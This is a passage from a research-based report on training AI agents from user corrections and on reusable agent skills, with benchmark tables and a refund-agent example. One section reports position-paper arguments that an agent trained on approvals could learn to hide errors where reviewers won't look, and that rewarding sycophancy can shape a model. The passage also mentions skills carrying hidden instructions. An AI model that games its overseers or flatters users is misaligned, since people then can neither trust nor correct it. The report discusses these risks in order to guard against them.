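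| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The only clear decline was in mathematics and coding for the smaller model. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models use the user's message less reliably. The other two models, from the Olmo family, improved slightly or stayed the same.

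The gains came from the users' reactions, not the old answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The choice of conversations also mattered. The 14,000 conversations came from a collection that keeps only about 3% of conversations, mainly those in which users complained or asked for changes. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved at following instructions, but its score in mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A company with plenty of logs should therefore select the conversations that contain real feedback.

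The method can also adapt a model to one person. After the model had 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in over 85% of cases. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. These results don't show how well the method works for agents on long jobs, where the user may complain at step 40 about something that went wrong at step 3.

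### OpenClaw-RL

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains an agent while people use it. The agent runs on the user's computer and sends its conversations to a server, where a second model, the judge, examines what happened after each of the agent's turns. Training runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait for it.

The judge extracts two kinds of signal. An *evaluative* signal shows only whether the turn went well. The judge rates the next message several times as suggesting success (+1), failure (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating is used. A *directive* signal shows what the agent should have done instead. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and compares each token's probability with and without it, much as in self-distillation.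 "Thanks, looks good" produces an evaluative signal but no hint.

Evaluative signals are frequent but crude, and directive ones are detailed but rare, so the system adds them together. To guard against bad hints, it picks the candidate that changes the model's most likely tokens the least, and it limits each token's signal to between −1 and +1. The "40" in the refund email would count as −1 instead of −1.39. In a test with a larger model, the agent needed about 12 sessions to learn the users' preferences with hints selected this way and 16 with randomly chosen hints.

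In the main experiment, simulated users gave school mathematics problems to an agent running on Qwen3-4B. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these wishes in the first message of a session. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first reply met the user's wishes in three sessions in a row.

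| Method | One model for each user | One model shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Evaluative only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Directive only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0, text memory | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee, text memory | 15.1 | 14.9 |

Using both signals together worked clearly better than using either one alone. But when each user had a separate model, training was no faster than saving preferences as text. It was faster only when the three users shared a model, perhaps because their wishes were related. For a shop with one reviewer, this experiment gives little reason to prefer training, except that text memories lengthen every prompt. The preferences were also much simpler than a refund policy. The teaching assistant, for example, was satisfied with any grading of at least 100 tokens.

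### Careless approvals as training data

All these methods assume that a person's reaction reveals something about the quality of the work, but a careless approval doesn't. Suppose 10% of the agent's drafts are wrong and the employee never rejects a correct one. If she catches 70% of the wrong drafts, 3.2% of the drafts she approves are wrong. If she catches only 13.6%, the figure is 8.8%, barely lower than the 10% among all drafts.

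Training the agent to win approvals can do more damage than training it to copy approved drafts, because the agent may change what the reviewer notices. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a system trained this way could learn to favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. For example, one version of the refund agent might show the order and the complaint next to each draft, while another shows only a smooth summary.

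| | Wrong drafts | Catch rate | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the evidence | 10% | 70% | 93.0% |
| Shows a smooth summary | 20% | 13.6% | 97.3% |

The second version is wrong twice as often but still gets more approvals, so training would favour it. This can happen without anyone intending it or the agent planning it. Mitchell and colleagues add a more worrying possibility, that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts of its work. Theirs is a position paper, and they don't measure this effect in a deployed agent.

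They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure before using them for training. The shop could have a second person check a random sample of approved refunds against the orders. They also suggest tracking whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. A simpler precaution is to train on edits and explained rejections and leave out bare approvals, since an edit shows someone read part of the draft. The shop would lose many examples of correct work but could replace them with refunds it has checked.

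### Pleasing the user

A careful user can also teach the wrong lesson by rewarding what she likes to hear. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. If the employee insists that a brand of teapot cracks only through misuse, self-distillation will make the agent less likely to offer refunds for that brand's cracked teapots, because the method measures how her message changes the model's answer, whether or not the message is true.

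Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over many conversations, and that their method can't tell harmful feedback from helpful feedback. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets each message. The problem can also arise in ordinary use. In *OpenClaw-RL*, the agent became better at helping a student hide the use of AI in homework, which the experiment counted as success, though a teacher would probably have disagreed.

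A company therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on its users' reactions. The shop could keep a set of refund cases with known answers, run each newly trained version on them and go back to the previous version if accuracy falls. The decline in Qwen3-4B's mathematics and coding is another reason for such a test, because users' complaints about tone and format wouldn't have revealed it.

### Several users, one model

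When users share a model, training it on one person's corrections changes the agent for everyone. Suppose one employee always changes "Dear Ms Lee" to "Hi Anna" and another does the reverse. If the model can't tell whose draft it is writing, it may settle on one greeting for both employees or switch between them unpredictably. A text memory can avoid this by keeping a separate file for each employee.

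A shared model can learn different preferences if the prompt contains a clue to which one applies. In the experiment by Misra and colleagues, that clue was the kind of document. A customer's complaint doesn't show which employee will review the reply, so the shop would have to put the employee's name in the prompt. It would also have to separate edits that express a personal taste, such as the choice of greeting, from edits that express a rule, such as the refund for a broken lamp, which should be the same whoever reviews the reply.

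### Privacy

Training on a correction requires its context. For the $48 edit, the training software needs the customer's complaint and probably her order, which may include her name and address. In *OpenClaw-RL*, conversations go from the user's computer to a training server, where several people's conversations may be used to train the same model. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that learning from user conversations requires transparency, consent and rules for how the data is used.

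The employee may agree to this, but no one has asked the customer whose complaint is in the prompt. The shop can reduce the risk by replacing names, addresses and order numbers before training, since the shipping rule doesn't depend on them. If a customer later asks the shop to erase her data, it can easily delete her complaint from a database, but the only sure way to remove its influence from the weights is to go back to a version of the model from before that training and retrain it without the complaint.

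## Are skills curated by people better than skills agents write?

A company that wants lessons it can read and delete can store them as skills instead of training them into a model. A skill can hold a whole procedure, not just the single rules an agent learns from corrections. In the best-known experiment, human-written skills helped agents a great deal, but skills that agents wrote for themselves didn't help at all. Those agents had no chance to practise or test what they wrote. A later system did research and tested the skills it wrote, and those skills came close to matching human-written ones.

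Agents wrote their own skills before the current skill format existed. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was a GPT-4 agent that played Minecraft. It wrote a small program for each new ability, tried it in the game and revised it after errors. Once a separate GPT-4 check accepted the result, the agent stored the program in a library, which it searched when it faced a similar task. Minecraft suits this kind of learning because a failed program does no lasting damage and the agent quickly gets feedback on whether it worked.

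### What a skill looks like

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the skill format that is now common. The company made it an open standard in December 2025, and within two days OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex (Willison, 2025).

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The instructions follow, in any form the author likes. The folder can also hold programs, reference documents and templates. A skill for the lamp shop's refund agent might read:

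```
---
name: damaged-goods-refund
description: Calculates and drafts refunds for goods that
  arrive broken, cracked or damaged. Use when a customer
  reports damage on arrival. Do not use when a customer
  has changed her mind about undamaged goods.
---
1. Open the order. Note the price of each damaged item
   and the shipping fee.
2. Check that nobody has already refunded the order.
3. Run scripts/refund_total.py to add the shipping fee
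   to the price of the damaged items.
4. Draft a short, friendly email that states the amount.
5. Submit the email for approval. Do not send it.
```

Example: one $40 lamp broken, shipping $8. Refund $48.

Several damaged items in one order: refund shipping once.
Customer abroad: read references/customs.md first.
```

When the agent starts work, the software puts only the name and description of each installed skill into its prompt, about 100 tokens per skill. If a customer then writes that her teapot arrived cracked, the agent can tell from the description that this skill applies and reads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens customs.md only if the customer lives abroad. It can run refund_total.py without reading it, so the code takes up no room in the prompt, and the program always adds the numbers the same way. Anthropic calls this gradual loading *progressive disclosure*. Thirty skills would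 add about 3,000 tokens to the prompt at the start of each job, however long their instructions are.

The agent reads a skill's instructions only if the description leads it to open the file. With a description like "Helps with refunds", it might load the skill for a customer who just dislikes her lamp, or overlook it when a customer reports damage without mentioning a refund.

Step 5 is only an instruction, so the shop still needs a gate in the runtime to hold the email for approval. A skill can also weaken such a gate, because the format has an experimental field that lists tools the skill may use without approval. Anyone who installs a skill from outside should check that field.

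### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents. It tested agents on 84 tasks from 11 fields, drawn from 322 candidates collected from 105 contributors. The tasks included analysing flood risk, converting laboratory results to common units and comparing hedge funds' holdings. Each task came with a container of files to work on, a reference solution and automatic tests to decide whether the agent passed. Contributors estimated that about 80% of the tasks would take a typical specialist over an hour without AI.

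Agents attempted each task under three conditions:

- With no skills, the agent received only the instructions for the task.
- With curated skills, it could also use the skills that the contributor had supplied.
- With self-written skills, it received none but had to write down the relevant procedures before it began.

The researchers tested seven configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it. They planned five attempts per task and condition and obtained 7,308 valid runs. Google's software for the Gemini models didn't support the self-written condition. The table shows the share of attempts that passed.

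| Model | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% |

Curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average and by at least 13.6 for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 with these skills beat the much larger Opus 4.5 without them. Skills that agents wrote themselves lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points across the five models tested with them. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.2, and the Claude models' pass rates hardly changed.

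The procedures agents wrote for themselves were often too vague to be useful. An agent might advise itself to use pandas, a common data-processing library, without noting which functions to use. In specialised fields such as manufacturing, agents often didn't realise they were missing any knowledge and used a general approach.

The benefit of curated skills varied widely between fields:

| Field | No skills | Curated skills | Gain in points |
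|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2% | 86.1% | 51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 42.9% | 41.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 44.0% | 23.2 |
| Natural science | 23.1% | 44.9% | 21.9 |
| Energy | 29.5% | 47.5% | 17.9 |
| Office work | 24.7% | 42.5% | 17.8 |
| Finance | 12.5% | 27.6% | 15.1 |
| Media production | 23.8% | 37.6% | 13.9 |
| Robotics | 20.0% | 27.0% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 41.3% | 47.3% | 6.0 |
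| Software engineering | 34.4% | 38.9% | 4.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn a lot about software and mathematics in training but little about factory procedures. That is plausible, but the figures at the top of the table come from very few tasks. Healthcare had two tasks and manufacturing had three, according to *SkillsBench Review*, Evaluating Evals' critique of the benchmark. A different pair of medical tasks could have produced a very different healthcare figure.

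Curated skills made results worse on 16 of the 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39 points, was on a task about merging category trees, and the next three were between 11 and 14 points. With about 35 runs per task and condition, a task that agents pass half the time would show a difference of 12 points or more about a third of the time by chance alone. Many of the 16 drops may therefore be noise, though the 39-point drop almost certainly isn't. Li and colleagues suspect that some skills gave conflicting or needlessly complicated guidance for work the model could already do.

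Pass rates rose by 18.6 points on tasks with two or three skills, 17.8 on tasks with one, and only 5.9 on tasks with four or more. When the skills were grouped by how much documentation they contained, compact and detailed skills added 17 to 19 points, while the most comprehensive ones lowered the pass rate by 2.9. These results suggest that a few focused skills help more than a long manual, but the groups covered different tasks, and only 140 runs used the comprehensive skills. Tasks that need four skills may also be harder to help with. A better test would give agents a short and a long skill for the same task.

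### Results with newer models

Newer models still benefit from skills. BenchFlow's June 2026 revision of its benchmark, *SkillsBench v1.1*, covers 87 tasks and 21 models. According to the team's announcement, which onusoz (2026) reposted, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. The 16.6-point gain is almost the same as in February, although the team had since corrected errors in the tasks and added stronger models. Agents with recent flagship models used the skills provided in 90–99% of runs, compared with about half for older ones.

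Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) reports the testing company's own runs up to 19 November. Skills raised the scores of ten models, including Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, by 17.6 to 25.4 points. Vals AI has 36 entries, so the full range may be wider. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best score with skills, 69.8%, at nine cents per test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52 per test.

Neither set of results includes self-written skills, so the finding that agents can't write useful ones still comes from tests of models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It may not hold for models released since.

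### What the writers knew

In SkillsBench, people had a large advantage over agents when writing skills. They had usually written the task and its solution too, so they knew what an agent would find difficult. Reviewers then ran agents with and without the skills before accepting a task. The agents had to write their skills from general knowledge, without practice or feedback. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of who wrote a skill from the effect of what the writer knew.

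The benchmark's rules forbade skills to contain file names, values or exact commands from the task, but some skills came very close. Evaluating Evals found that the skill for comparing hedge funds' holdings mentioned the quarters the task asked about. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about counting flood days at American river stations. Its three skills explained which service supplies the water levels, gave the address of the flood thresholds and included code for counting the days, so an agent that followed all three had little left to work out. For a company whose skills cover a whole class of jobs, the 16-point gain may be nearer the upper limit than the likely result.

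Evaluating Evals proposes that one person write the task and another write the skill from a general description of the work. For the lamp shop, that would mean testing the refund skill on complaints its author had never seen.

The self-written condition also produced skills in an unusual way. An article about skills that O'Reilly republished cites an engineer who objected that asking a fresh model to write a procedure and use it at once amounts to asking it to think harder. He repeated the test with skills drawn from real debugging sessions and got much better results. One engineer's replication is weak evidence, but his objection is sound, because a model doesn't gain knowledge by writing down only what it already knows.

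Other experiments with unpractised agents had results similar to those of SkillsBench. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on 56 tasks and found no significant gain from generated skills, which did about as well as a control text of the same length. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, agents almost always loaded the skills they had written, which took extra turns and rarely improved accuracy. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that tests and manages the skills it writes. It did better with these skills than with none, but worse than with human-written ones.

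### When the agent has to find the skill

In SkillsBench, the right skills were already installed. Liu and colleagues tested agents that had to pick out the right skills or search for them. They gathered 34,198 public skills, whose descriptions alone take up roughly 3.4 million tokens, so an agent can't have them all in its prompt.

The simplest search compared the task's text with the skills' descriptions and returned the five closest matches. These included 47% of the skills that belonged to the task. An agent that wrote its own queries, inspected the results and searched again found 65.5%. The table shows how often two models then passed the SkillsBench tasks.

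| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, to load if it chose | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The same, mixed with similar but unhelpful skills | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five skills from a search that included the curated ones | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five skills from a search without the curated ones | 38.4% | 19.7% |
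| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude gained 20 points when it had to load the curated skills, but less than five when it had to find them in the large collection. When the collection didn't include the curated skills, Claude gained three points, which could easily be chance with three attempts at each of 84 tasks. Qwen and a third model, Kimi K2.5, did slightly worse with this version of the collection than with no skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models more easily.

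A shop with thirty skills may still have trouble, even though it doesn't have to search 34,000. Claude did almost eight points worse with the mixture in the third row, which contained only about five skills per task. It loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when they were the only ones available and in 31% when they were mixed with others. A shop with separate skills for "refunds", "returns" and "customer complaints" risks the same confusion.

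An agent can recover some of the loss by adapting the skills it finds. Liu and colleagues had agents read the retrieved skills, try the task, judge the result and write a new skill from the useful parts. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the search included the curated skills, but didn't improve when they were left out. Rewriting seems to help an agent use the knowledge in the retrieved skills, but it can't supply what they lack. Kimi's rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even with the curated skills included, probably because it misjudged which skills were useful.

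The method also worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills. Claude passed 57.7% of attempts without skills, 61.4% with skills it had found and 65.5% with skills it had rewritten. Some of the gain with rewritten skills may come from the practice attempt, which the agent without skills didn't get.

### OpenSkill

The best case for self-written skills comes from Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*. Their system lets an agent look things up and test its work, but never shows it the benchmark's tests or answers. It works in these steps:

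1. The agent reads the task and searches documentation, code and papers for relevant knowledge. It also looks for facts to check against, such as the number of rows in a public dataset.
2. It writes between one and four skills.
3. A separate model session turns the facts into automatic tests.
4. The agent tries the task with its skills and runs those tests. If some fail, it revises the skills, searching again if it lacks knowledge, for up to three rounds.
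5. The software freezes the skills, and an agent uses them in the real test.

Yan and colleagues tried this on SkillsBench. Skill Creator, in the table, is Anthropic's tool for drafting and improving skills.

| Skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Self-written in one go | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Skill Creator | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Human-written | 44.5% | 44.8% |

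OpenSkill came within one to three points of the human-written skills. This seriously challenges the idea that useful skills need a human author, since both models had failed to write useful skills in the original experiment. The table also weakens the original finding because the results evidently depend heavily on small differences in set-up. Writing skills in one go raised GPT-5.2's score by 7.2 points here but lowered it by 5.6 in SkillsBench, even though the model and benchmark were the same.

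The results vary widely between fields. With Opus, OpenSkill beat the human-written skills in software by 59.9% to 38.8%, but passed no manufacturing tasks, compared with 46.7% for the human-written skills. With GPT-5.2, it scored 27.9% in healthcare, compared with 90.0% for the human-written skills. Good software documentation is on the web, but much of the knowledge used in factories and laboratories isn't. The lamp shop's rule about shipping fees isn't on the web either, so OpenSkill couldn't discover it.

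OpenSkill's tests were also only a rough guide to the real results. They passed the agent's work on 58 of 84 tasks, but only 33 of those earned credit from the real tests. They failed its work on the other 26, but 8 of those earned credit. Overall, they agreed with the real tests on 61% of tasks, while always predicting failure would have been right on 51%. Extra rounds of revision could also lower scores. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, the score fell from 82.7% with three rounds to 78.0% with ten, apparently because the agent was fitting its skills to its own imperfect tests.

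OpenSkill also wrote new skills for each task after reading it, so its skills were at least as close to the tasks as the human-written ones. The experiment doesn't show whether they would help with a later version of the same job. Yan and colleagues found that weaker models could use the skills Opus had written, but only tested this on the same tasks.

### A popular lesson that was wrong

An agent can learn both useful and false lessons from practice. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, a November study by IBM researchers, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents write one to three short lessons after each practice task in AppWorld, which simulates email, payment and shopping apps. AppWorld's own checks showed whether each attempt had succeeded. The software then merged lessons that meant the same thing into *guidelines* and recorded how many lessons supported each one.

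DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of new tasks without guidelines and 89.3% with all 191 of its own guidelines, which nobody had curated. So agents can learn from experience when they have practice and reliable feedback, which SkillsBench's agents lacked.

One well-supported guideline for services that return long lists in pages was to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the service's default was 5, so the agent took the first page of five items for the last page and stopped. It failed a task that it had passed without any guidelines. An agent that made this mistake in the lamp shop would refund only five of the sixty buyers of cracked lamps.

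Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand. The new version told the agent to set the page limit itself and continue until a page came back empty, which works whatever the default is. The agent passed the task again. Its score on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a gain of only about four tasks, and the researchers treat differences of fewer than five tasks as noise.

The number of lessons behind a guideline shows how often agents reached that conclusion, not whether it was right. If all the runs rely on the same wrong assumption, they will all lead to the same mistake. IBM's software could not detect harmful or outdated guidelines, and Jayaram and colleagues write that they wouldn't let such a memory run unattended without that ability. A person who knew the service could see the problem by reading one line.

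Preferring a short, tidy list can also discard useful guidelines. The researchers first asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules, the kind of list a person would want. The twelve it produced read well but raised DeepSeek's score by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. Three-quarters of the 191 guidelines each came from a single lesson, and the short list had dropped most of that detail. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with about 29 selected guidelines than with all 199. An editor should therefore correct or remove wrong guidelines, be slow to cut those that are merely rare, and let the software select the ones each job needs.

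### Reviewing a change to a skill

It may be most practical for the agent to draft a skill and a person to check it. Anthropic advises users to do a job with the agent and then have it record what worked and what went wrong. The O'Reilly article recommends the same but adds a human review, because the agent tends to cover the usual case and miss the exceptions that only the team knows about.

Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* notes that skills are ordinary files, so teams can keep every version in Git, the system programmers use to track changes. It adds that product managers and analysts write skills too. Metavert, a commentary site, describes teams that review skills as they review code. Colleagues comment on individual lines and suggest edits, automatic checks look for missing sections, and nobody can publish a change without approval. The description is second-hand and gives no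 figures for how common the practice is or how many bad changes reviewers catch.

In the lamp shop, the agent might propose deleting "refund shipping once" after an employee increased one refund for two broken lamps. The manager should see the old and new text next to the case that prompted the change. She may know that the two lamps came in separate parcels, each with its own shipping fee, so the rule should stay but needs an exception. Her review matters more here than when she approves a single email, because an error in the skill affects every later refund.

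Reading a skill isn't enough to show that it works. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports that, of 145 real skills from companies and public catalogues, 94.5% passed structural checks and 86.2% passed a model's review of their content. IBM's faulty guideline might have passed both. The paper therefore recommends running live agents with and without each skill, as SkillsBench does. A team without test cases can generate some with the method in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), which builds realistic tasks from the skill. The shop already has better test cases in its old complaints, because it knows the correct refunds for them.

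Skills from strangers need a stricter review because the programs in them run with the agent's permissions. The O'Reilly article cites a security study that found at least one exploitable weakness, such as hidden instructions or a way to leak data, in 26.1% of 31,132 community skills. Anthropic advises reading every file in a stranger's skill before installing it and looking closely at anything that connects to an outside website.

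### What curation costs

None of these studies measured how long people spend writing, checking and updating skills, so a company has to estimate whether a skill is worth the effort. Suppose the refund skill takes four hours to write and an hour a month to maintain, or 16 hours in the first year. If the skill raises the share of correct drafts from 80% to 90%, and a wrong draft takes ten minutes to correct, it saves 20 hours a year at 100 refunds a month. At 50 refunds a month it saves only ten hours, so the shop would do better to correct the drafts by hand.

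IBM's full set of guidelines used 78% more tokens per task than no guidelines, because the agent received the whole set again at every step. A smaller set of 47 guidelines used 27% more tokens than no guidelines and produced about 60% of the full set's gain in completed tasks. Skills that load only when needed should use fewer tokens, provided the agent picks the right ones.

Agents find it harder to pick the right skill as a library grows, because more of the descriptions are similar. The O'Reilly article reports that Atlassian, a software company, recommends fewer than five skills per agent. For very large collections, the article describes a study that arranged skills in a tree, so that an agent chose a broad area first and then a branch. The study also moved rarely used skills to a separate index. This setup worked better than one flat list in libraries of 200 to 200,000 skills, and the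 advantage grew with size.

Skills go out of date, as stored corrections do. A new model may also handle refunds well enough without instructions and do worse when it has to follow old ones. The O'Reilly article recommends repeating the test with and without the skill and retiring the skill once the results no longer differ. Even then, the shop should keep its own shipping rule, since no new model will know it, and delete the advice on writing a friendly email.
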